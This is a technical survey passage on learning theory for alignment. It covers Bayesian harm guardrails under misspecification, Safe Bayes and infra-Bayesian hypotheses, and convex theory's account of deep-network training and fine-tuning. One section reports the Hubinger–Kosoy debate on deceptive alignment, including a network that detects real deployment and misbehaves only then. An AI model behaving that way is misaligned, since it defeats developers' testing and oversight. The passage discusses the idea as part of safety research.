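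Bengio and colleagues tested this guardrail in a simulated game with ten possible actions. An action's reward depends on hidden numbers, and a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. The true theory was one of 1,024 candidates with equal priors, so a 95 percent guarantee required α below 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. With intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail based on the simple average, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes fewer.

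One open problem they list is how to limit this overcaution. Another is how to work with theories that explain only part of the data, which might remove the need for one theory that is right about everything.

### When no theory is right

The statistician Robert Berk studied the misspecified case, in which the prior omits the true hypothesis, in 1966. The posterior then generally concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest KL divergence from the truth. Bengio and colleagues point out that their convergence result still holds if these closest hypotheses replace the true one. But the hypothesis closest to the truth overall can still be badly wrong about harm.

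Suppose a dangerous situation makes up one in 10,000 observations and leads to harm half the time. Theory A gets this right, but puts the chance of a common event at 53 percent when it is really 50. Theory B gets the common event right, but puts the risk of harm in the dangerous situation at 0.1 percent. KL divergence averages over all observations, so A's divergence is 0.0018 and B's is 0.0003. After 100,000 observations, the odds typically favour B by about 10⁶⁶ to 1. Even with α at 10⁻¹⁴, the guardrail has dropped A and reports a 50 percent risk as 0.1 percent.

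If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may not settle. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives the example of a learner who believes that a fair coin lands heads either 20 or 80 percent of the time. The odds in favour of 80 percent are 4^(heads − tails). After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the learner is practically certain of one of two equally wrong hypotheses. Further tosses can make it just as certain of the other.

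### A regression that gets the noise wrong

The main experiment in that paper, which the pair published in shortened form in 2017, shows that Bayesian learning can do badly for a long time even when one hypothesis is clearly best. The task is to predict a number from up to 50 features, of which only the first four matter. Every hypothesis is a linear function plus normally distributed noise of constant size. But the noise in the data is not constant, because half the examples are noisy and in the other half all the features and the number to predict are exactly zero.

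The posterior shifted towards models with many useless features, even though these easy examples lie exactly on the correct line and the class contains the correct linear function. Until there were about 100 examples, the expected squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis. The posterior then recovered, but this took longer when there were 100 possible features. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with unlimited features it would never recover, though their experiments can't show this. When the noise really was constant, Bayesian learning did very well.

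The log-prior bound still holds here in a weaker form. The inequality ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x) applies to any hypothesis μ in the prior, true or not, so the learner's total log loss exceeds that of μ by at most log(1/w), where w is the prior weight of μ. In the experiment, the Bayesian average even had a lower log loss than the best single hypothesis. By mixing many complicated models, it could predict very little noise at the easy point and more elsewhere, which no model with constant noise can do. But this mixing also made its estimates of the average outcome poor away from the easy point, so its squared error was high.

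This can happen only because the class of distributions is not convex, even though the class of linear functions is. The average of two normal distributions with different centres or widths is not normal, so it can predict better than any single normal distribution. Making the class convex would mean allowing every mixture of normal distributions, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

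### Learning more slowly

Their repair changes Bayes' rule to

posterior ∝ prior × (probability of the data)^η,

where η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Ordinary Bayesian learning has η = 1. With η = 0.5, each observation counts half as much, so the posterior is slower to commit to models that fit by accident.

The Safe Bayesian method chooses η by trying several values and checking how well the posterior at each stage predicts the next observation. The basic version scores a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior instead of the average of all of them, so a posterior does not score well if only the average predicts well. In a variant of the experiment with 100 examples, the method chose η ≈ 0.4. It needed only about twice as many examples when the model was wrong as when it was right, as expected if half of the examples carry little information. When the model was right,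 the method did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian learning. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian methods did not work.

An earlier theorem by Grünwald guarantees that a version of this method, which averages the posteriors from all stages, converges to the best hypothesis in the class. The theorem requires a limit on how much the hypotheses' probabilities can differ and enough prior probability near the best hypothesis.

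Finding the best hypothesis doesn't make a guardrail safe, however. With η = 0.1, the odds against theory A after 100,000 observations would be about four million to 1 instead of 10⁶⁶ to 1, so the guardrail would still keep A, but it would drop A after a million observations.

### Hypotheses that leave some things open

Another response is to let a hypothesis be incomplete. In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with the term "credal set" for such a set when it is closed and convex. The learner prefers actions with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set. Realizability then requires only that some set in the prior contains the true distribution.

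This would help Theory A, for example. Suppose it allowed any probability from 45 to 55 percent for the common event, but still put the risk in the dangerous situation at one half. The theory would then include the truth, and the common event would no longer count against it.

Requiring the sets to be convex loses no generality here. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so adding all the weighted averages of a set's members doesn't change its worst-case expected reward.

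*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves a guarantee for a learner that repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards and doesn't know which credal set is correct. Over N rounds, the learner's expected total shortfall grows no faster than √N, up to logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

But this shortfall is measured against the worst case of the true set, which is a lower standard than the best achievable reward. Suppose the true set allows a red machine to pay out between 40 and 80 percent of the time and a blue machine between 50 and 55 percent. The cautious choice is blue, because its worst case is better. If red actually pays out 80 percent of the time, a learner that always plays blue gives up at least 25 percentage points in every round, yet has no shortfall by this standard. The widest possible set, which includes all distributions, always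 contains the true one, but its worst case is so bad that the guarantee is useless. Someone therefore still has to choose sets that are wide enough to contain the true distribution but narrow enough to give a useful guarantee.

The approach may also require a lot of computation. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* left open when such an algorithm can run efficiently and did not cover agents whose actions have lasting effects. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) has since applied the approach to reinforcement learning. In the 2021 discussion, Kosoy said that an infra-Bayesian hypothesis should model only the parts of reality that the available computing power allows. Christiano was fairly uncertain whether the approach would work.

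### Realizability or gradient descent

The discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* also covered which assumption matters more for deep learning. Evan Hubinger first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew the objection when others explained that Bayesian updating stood for the training process, not the model it produces. But he still thought most of the danger lay in the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating.

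In Hubinger's view, gradient descent is more like picking the single most probable hypothesis than tracking many. Having the honest model in the class doesn't help if a deceptive model fits the training data and is easier to find. He expected developers to keep using this kind of local search because it takes much less compute than tracking many hypotheses. Training several networks might not help either, since networks trained in the same way tend to make similar predictions.

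Kosoy replied that the inner alignment problem exists even for perfect Bayesians, so solving it for them is real progress. She expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian learning, meaning that it learns from a reasonable number of examples relative to some rich prior. She considered the lack of a good mathematical theory of deep learning a separate, broader problem. Developers could meanwhile look for disagreement among networks with different random starting points, or estimate a network's confidence in other ways.

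Kosoy also proposed training a network on many artificial environments drawn from a prior, rewarding it more for asking for help than for making a badly wrong prediction. Hubinger objected that a deceptive network could recognize when it was in real use and misbehave only then. Kosoy answered that if the real environment is also a draw from that prior, nothing distinguishes real use from training. If Hubinger thought something did, she argued, he was rejecting the realizability assumption and should concede that this assumption was the main weakness, rather than the gap between Bayesian and deep learning.

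Hubinger had taken realizability to mean only that the truth has a positive prior probability. Kosoy explained that because the bounds depend on the size of that probability, one can in effect treat the truth as a draw from the prior. Hubinger agreed that on this definition the difficulty lay in realizability, but he seriously questioned whether the assumption could apply in practice.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter reject several arguments that advanced imitation learners could cause human extinction, including Hubinger and colleagues' argument about deceptive alignment.

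Omitting the true hypothesis from the prior and following only the most probable hypothesis are separate weaknesses, and fixing one does not fix the other. Grünwald and van Ommen's learner did badly because of the first, without any gradient descent, and the second can lead to bad results even when the truth is in the class. A network trained by gradient descent on real data may have both.

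## When convex theory predicts deep network training, and what it leaves out

Nobody has proved that gradient descent finds a good solution for a realistic deep network, but the loss usually falls smoothly in practice. Since 2025, researchers have found that the loss often follows formulas proved only for convex losses. This is the best evidence that nonconvexity often does little harm to training. But the formulas describe how low the loss goes, and an alignment guarantee usually depends on which function the network learns.

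### Where the convex bound comes from

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient g of the loss on a small batch of examples and moves the weights from w to w − ηg, where η is the learning rate. Let w* be a point with the lowest loss, D the distance from the starting weights to w*, and G a limit on the size of the gradients. One step changes the squared distance to w* by

−2η g·(w − w*) + η²‖g‖².

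Convexity enters here. A convex loss lies above its tangents, so g·(w − w*) is on average at least the excess loss, which is the current loss minus the lowest one. The squared distance starts at D² and can't fall below zero. Adding up T steps with a constant learning rate therefore gives

average excess loss ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

Larger steps reduce the first term, which reflects the distance training has to cover, but increase the second, which reflects noise. With D = G = 1 and 10,000 steps, the best learning rate is 0.01, which makes each term 0.005. Halving this bound takes four times as many steps.

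Bu, Xu and Mao (2026) point out in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* that the proof needs the tangent inequality to hold only along the path of training, so the whole loss doesn't have to be convex. A training run may never have to cross the ridges of high loss between reordered copies of a network.

### Why the last step matters

The bound above covers the average loss over all steps, but developers normally use the weights from the last step. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, use a bound on the last step that Aaron Defazio and colleagues published in 2023. Let the learning rate at step t be γη_t, where the schedule η_t sets the shape and the base rate γ sets the scale. Then

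excess loss at step T ≤ D²/(2γS) + γG²B,

where S is the sum of all the η_t, and B is roughly half the sum of η_t²/(η_{t+1} + … + η_T). The denominator is the total movement still available after step t. A large step near the end adds a lot to B, because little movement remains to correct it.

The convex bound explains why developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training. With the best base rate, the bound is a multiple of DG/√T. For a constant schedule, the multiple contains a logarithm, so it grows from 3.3 after 10,000 steps to 3.9 after a million. If the rate stays constant for 80 percent of training and then falls linearly to zero, the multiple is about 2.2 for any long run. This schedule is called warmup-stable-decay (WSD), and its final phase is called the cooldown.

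Schaipp and colleagues compared the bound at every step of a run with the loss of a Llama-type language model with 210 million weights. They used WSD and the older cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls along half a cosine wave. The bound and the loss followed very similar curves, including a sudden drop when the WSD cooldown begins. A standard bound on the best loss so far did not reproduce these shapes. The drop also appeared when they minimized a convex function of two variables, so it doesn't require a deep network. In the theory, the drop is clearly visible only if the gradients do not shrink to zero, which could be due to noise in the data or kinks in the loss.

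They then used the bound to choose learning rates. For a developer extending a tuned WSD run of 50,000 steps, the bound implies lowering the rate to 52.5 percent of its old value if the new run is twice as long, and to 37.5 percent if it is four times as long. On models with 124 and 210 million weights, this reduced the validation loss by around 0.01 compared with keeping the old rate. They estimate that matching that loss at the old rate would take 6 to 7 percent more training. The bound also implies that the best base rate roughly doubles when the cooldown grows from 20 percent of training to all of it. Measurements on the smaller model matched this almost exactly, and the longer cooldown lowered the final loss from 2.966 to 2.954.

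The theory covers SGD, but the language models were trained with AdamW, which scales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients and shrinks the weights. The bound therefore can't explain why one optimizer works better than another. Schaipp and colleagues extended the proof to mirror descent, a family of methods that includes SGD, and also found the pattern in image classifiers trained with SGD. They say they have no explanation for why a convex theory fits nonconvex training so well.

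### Forecasting the rest of a run

Bu, Xu and Mao estimated D, G and the final loss from the data. The fitted D and G no longer measure a distance or a gradient, so the formula can also be applied to AdamW and other optimizers. They fitted the formula to half of a run's steps and predicted the loss at the other half, for an image classifier and for GPT-2 with 124 million weights. After a short initial phase, the fit explained at least 95 percent of the variation in loss in every case. The exception for the initial phase is to be expected, since earlier studies had found strong negative curvature in many directions at the start of training, which soon fades.

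Defazio (2026), in *ScheduleFree+*, brings practice closer to the theory by averaging weights during training. The method keeps one set of weights that takes the gradient steps and another that is their running average. It computes each gradient at a mixture of the two, typically 90 percent average, and the average is the model that developers use. For a convex loss, the average's excess loss falls at least as fast as 1/√t, up to a constant. Defazio fitted the curve

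loss = a/√(t + b) + c

to the run of a model with 500 million weights on 500 billion tokens. The stretch from 5 to 15 percent of the run was enough to predict the remaining losses almost exactly.

Nonconvexity still caused a problem when weights were averaged. Many networks contain normalization layers, which largely cancel changes in the overall size of the weights before them. Those weights tend to settle at a fixed size, like points on a sphere, and their average is smaller because it lies inside the sphere. Smaller weights produce larger gradients, which in effect raises the learning rate during training. Defazio had to correct for this increase. With all the corrections, a model with 120 million weights reached the same loss as conventional training in 31 percent less time on a very long run.

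The forecasts also extend to larger models. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) keep the number of training tokens per weight fixed and scale the learning rate by 1/√T. Loss curves from models of different sizes then nearly coincide after rescaling. The convex bound gives a formula for their common shape, and a separately fitted scaling law gives the final loss. Using models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion weights, they predicted the loss curve of a 7-billion-weight model to within 0.5 percent, excluding the initial phase. Including the whole run raised the average error from 0.16 to at least 0.71 percent. Convex theory doesn't explain how the final loss depends on model size. In one fit, ten times as much computation reduces the excess loss by 19 percent, but that figure comes entirely from the data.

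An accurate forecast doesn't show which explanation is correct either. In *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a different formula to at most three runs and accurately predicted the loss under schedules they had not used. They can derive their formula for quadratic losses if the curvature and noise follow certain power laws. Another account compares the loss to a river valley, where training bounces between steep walls as it drifts downstream, and the cooldown lets it settle on the valley floor. Defazio notes that such a valley can be convex.

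### Wide networks as linear models

Training might look convex because it barely moves the weights. Near its starting weights θ₀, a network is close to the linear model

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

This is linear in the weights θ, though not in the input x. If it holds throughout training, squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the weights, and the outputs that training can reach form a convex class. The gradients ∇f(x; θ₀) act as fixed features of the input. Their inner product for two inputs, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much training on one input affects the output for the other.

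Width makes the approximation better. Take a network with m hidden units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ uᵢvᵢx,

in which every weight starts at 1 or −1. Raising the slope by 1 takes a change of only about 1/(2√m) in each weight, which is 0.005 for 10,000 units. The linear model then gets the slope wrong by at most 0.0025. In the limit of infinite width, with suitably scaled random starting weights, the kernel doesn't change at all during gradient descent, as theorists proved in 2018. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's guarantee for games between wide networks relies on the same effect.

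When convex theory predicts training well, the network does not learn new features. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) describes how this depends on the size of the starting weights. Large starting weights lead to "lazy" training, which provably reaches the lowest training loss exponentially fast but can generalize poorly. With small starting weights, the hidden units can turn towards useful directions in the data before they grow. This changes the gradients, so the linear model from the start of training no longer applies.

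Under lazy training, alignment theorems no longer need a separate convexity assumption, but they need a stronger realizability assumption. For example, a fully fine-tuned student's gain would again be at least its misfit under squared error, but only if the fixed features could express the true function. It would not be enough for some setting of the network's weights to express it.

### When fine-tuning is nearly linear

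A pretrained network doesn't start from random weights, so the infinite-width theorem from 2018 does not cover fine-tuning. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) proved a version that does, provided that an infinitely wide pretrained model could already solve the task with a suitable prompt. For example, a model can classify a film review if we append "This is ___" and compare its probabilities for "great" and "terrible". If these are already nearly right, training has little to change. A newly added classification layer with random weights fails the condition. On 14 language tasks, fine-tuning with a meaningful prompt often but not always behaved like the linear model.

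According to *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026), the evidence that the linear approximation holds for pretrained language models is still empirical. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) checks the approximation on LLaMA-3-8B, which is much larger than the models in the early experiments.

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) encourages linearity by adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss. It proves that a strong enough penalty keeps the weights in a region where the network's smoothness bounds the error of the linear model. The proof assumes squared error and gradient descent, and the bound grows with training time.

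They tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a change to some of the weight matrices. It writes each change as a product BA of two thin matrices, so there are far fewer numbers to train. The model was RoBERTa-base, with 125 million weights. These are the results for classifying the sentiment of film reviews:

| Penalty λ | Distance between the network's and the linear model's outputs | KL divergence between their predictions | Network's accuracy |
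|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.79 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 0.56 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 1.71 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

Strong penalties brought the network closer to the linear model, with little loss of accuracy up to λ = 10, but weak ones moved it further away. Even the smallest divergence on this task is more than half the divergence between a 50 percent and a 90 percent chance. Agreement was better on a second task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, where divergences were between 0.11 and 0.21. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues consider the linear model useful for predicting which tasks and layers will fine-tune well, but the divergences are too large to justify treating a fine-tuned network as linear in a proof about its individual predictions.

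LoRA also lacks the convex class that some theorems need. Even if a network's output were exactly linear in its weight matrices, the average of two rank-8 changes could have rank 16, which a rank-8 adapter can't represent. The class becomes convex only if one of the adapter's two thin matrices, A or B, stays fixed. A nearly does so early in training when B starts at zero.

### Averaging the weights of trained networks

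If two fine-tuned networks share a starting point and both stay close to the linear model around it, averaging their weights is almost the same as averaging their outputs. With a convex loss, the averaged network's loss is then at most about the mean of the two networks' losses. For f(x) = uvx, suppose two fine-tuning runs start at (u, v) = (1, 1) and end at (1.2, 1) and (1, 1.2). Both have a slope of 1.2, and their average, (1.1, 1.1), has a slope of 1.21. Averaging can fail for settings that are far apart, such as (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

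The same reasoning applies to combining what several models learned in fine-tuning by adding up their weight changes. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) describes how linearized fine-tuning makes the results more predictable.

Before averaging the weights of networks trained from different random starts, one usually has to put their hidden units in matching order. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies designs that remove this need by fixing some weights in advance, so that units are no longer interchangeable. This works only if the units still differ on the inputs the network receives. If a unit has no access to one pixel but neighbouring pixels predict that pixel's value, the unit can still take over another unit's role. The same features may then end up in different units in different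 runs, and averaging the weights can fail.

### When training stops short

*Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) proves that SGD, Adam and many related methods have a positive probability of never approaching the lowest expected loss when training certain fully connected networks. The result applies to networks whose activation is flat over some range, as ReLU is below zero, unless the best prediction is the same for every input.

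The cause is that all the units in a layer can start out inactive. The network's output is then constant and no gradient reaches the layer's incoming weights, so the units stay inactive forever. In a layer of n ReLU units that follows another ReLU layer of the same width, a unit is always inactive if its n incoming weights and bias all start out negative. If the signs are random, the probability that this happens to every unit in the layer is 2^(−n(n+1)), which is 1 in 64 for two units and about 10^(−33) for ten.

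Do and colleagues acknowledge that a positive probability alone is a weak conclusion, but they also prove that the probability approaches one if depth grows fast enough relative to width. With two units per layer, 300 layers are enough for a 99 percent chance of at least one inactive layer. Large language models have thousands of units per layer and connections that bypass each layer, so this failure is not a practical threat to them.

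Boursier and Flammarion give an example that width does not fix. Take three data points, with x = −0.9, 0 and 0.9 and y = 1, 0.1 and 1. Two ReLU units can fit them exactly:

f(x) = max(0, x + 0.1) + max(0, −1.11x).

But if the starting weights are small enough, a network with one hidden ReLU layer of any width ends up predicting 0.7 at all three points. This is the best straight-line fit, with a mean squared error of 0.18.

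While the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero, and training turns every active unit with a positive output weight toward the same direction. The units line up before they grow and then behave like a single unit that is active on all three points. Any unit with a negative output weight would increase the loss, so none develops, and training stops. The proof assumes infinitely small steps, but an experiment with ordinary gradient descent on similar data gave the same result. Lazy training would avoid this outcome, but the network would not learn features.

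These results are compatible with the successful forecasts because the forecasts estimate the final loss from data. Bu, Xu and Mao replace the lowest possible loss with the loss where training ends up, so a run that settles at a poor solution can still follow a convex curve. To apply a theorem that assumes an exact minimizer, one needs to know how far that solution is from the best one in the class, which the fitted curve doesn't measure.

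### The same loss, a different function

Even when training does reach the lowest loss, several functions may share it. Consider a network with two inputs,

f(x) = (u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂,

and a single training example, x = (2, 1) with y = 2. Suppose all four weights start at the same value s, so the initial output is zero, and training follows the gradient in tiny steps until the loss is zero.

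| Starting value s | Learned function | Training loss | Prediction for the new input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂ | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.001 | about x₁ | 0 | 0.001 |

With s = 10, the weights move by only 0.2 percent, so training is lazy and uses both inputs. With s = 0.001, the larger input makes its weights grow much faster, and the network comes to rely on it almost entirely. The function class contains every linear function of the two inputs, so it is convex, and it contains the true function if that function is linear. Convexity and realizability don't determine which function training finds, and the final loss is the same for both values of s.

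Larger networks have the same freedom wherever the training data don't cover some directions. Bürgin and colleagues note that data and internal representations often occupy few dimensions. A change to the weights can then barely affect a network's output on the inputs it encounters but substantially alter it on others. For instance, a unit that estimates a missing pixel from its neighbours works only as long as the pixels stay correlated.

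For example, Razin, Lin and colleagues compared explicit and implicit reward models. Both learned the preferences in the training data, but on paraphrases the explicit model was always right and the implicit one almost always wrong. The models weren't identical, since they computed their rewards differently, but nobody could have predicted the difference on paraphrases from the training loss alone.

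Loss forecasts are also too coarse to detect changes in rare behaviour. Suppose a language model's probability for the right token falls from 90 to 1 percent on one token in 100,000. Its average loss rises by only 0.000045, whereas a 0.5 percent error in a forecast loss of 2.5 is 0.0125, nearly 300 times as large. A dangerous change in behaviour could affect the loss even less. An accurate forecast of a reward model's loss would still leave its reward underdetermined, and likelihood displacement can happen while the loss falls exactly as expected.

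Researchers can forecast some behaviour by measuring it directly. *Universal scaling law* extends its method to test scores such as accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks models to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. To forecast a safety property this way, developers would need a test for it and smaller models whose scores follow a regular trend. The forecast would apply to the situations in the test, but a model could behave differently in others.
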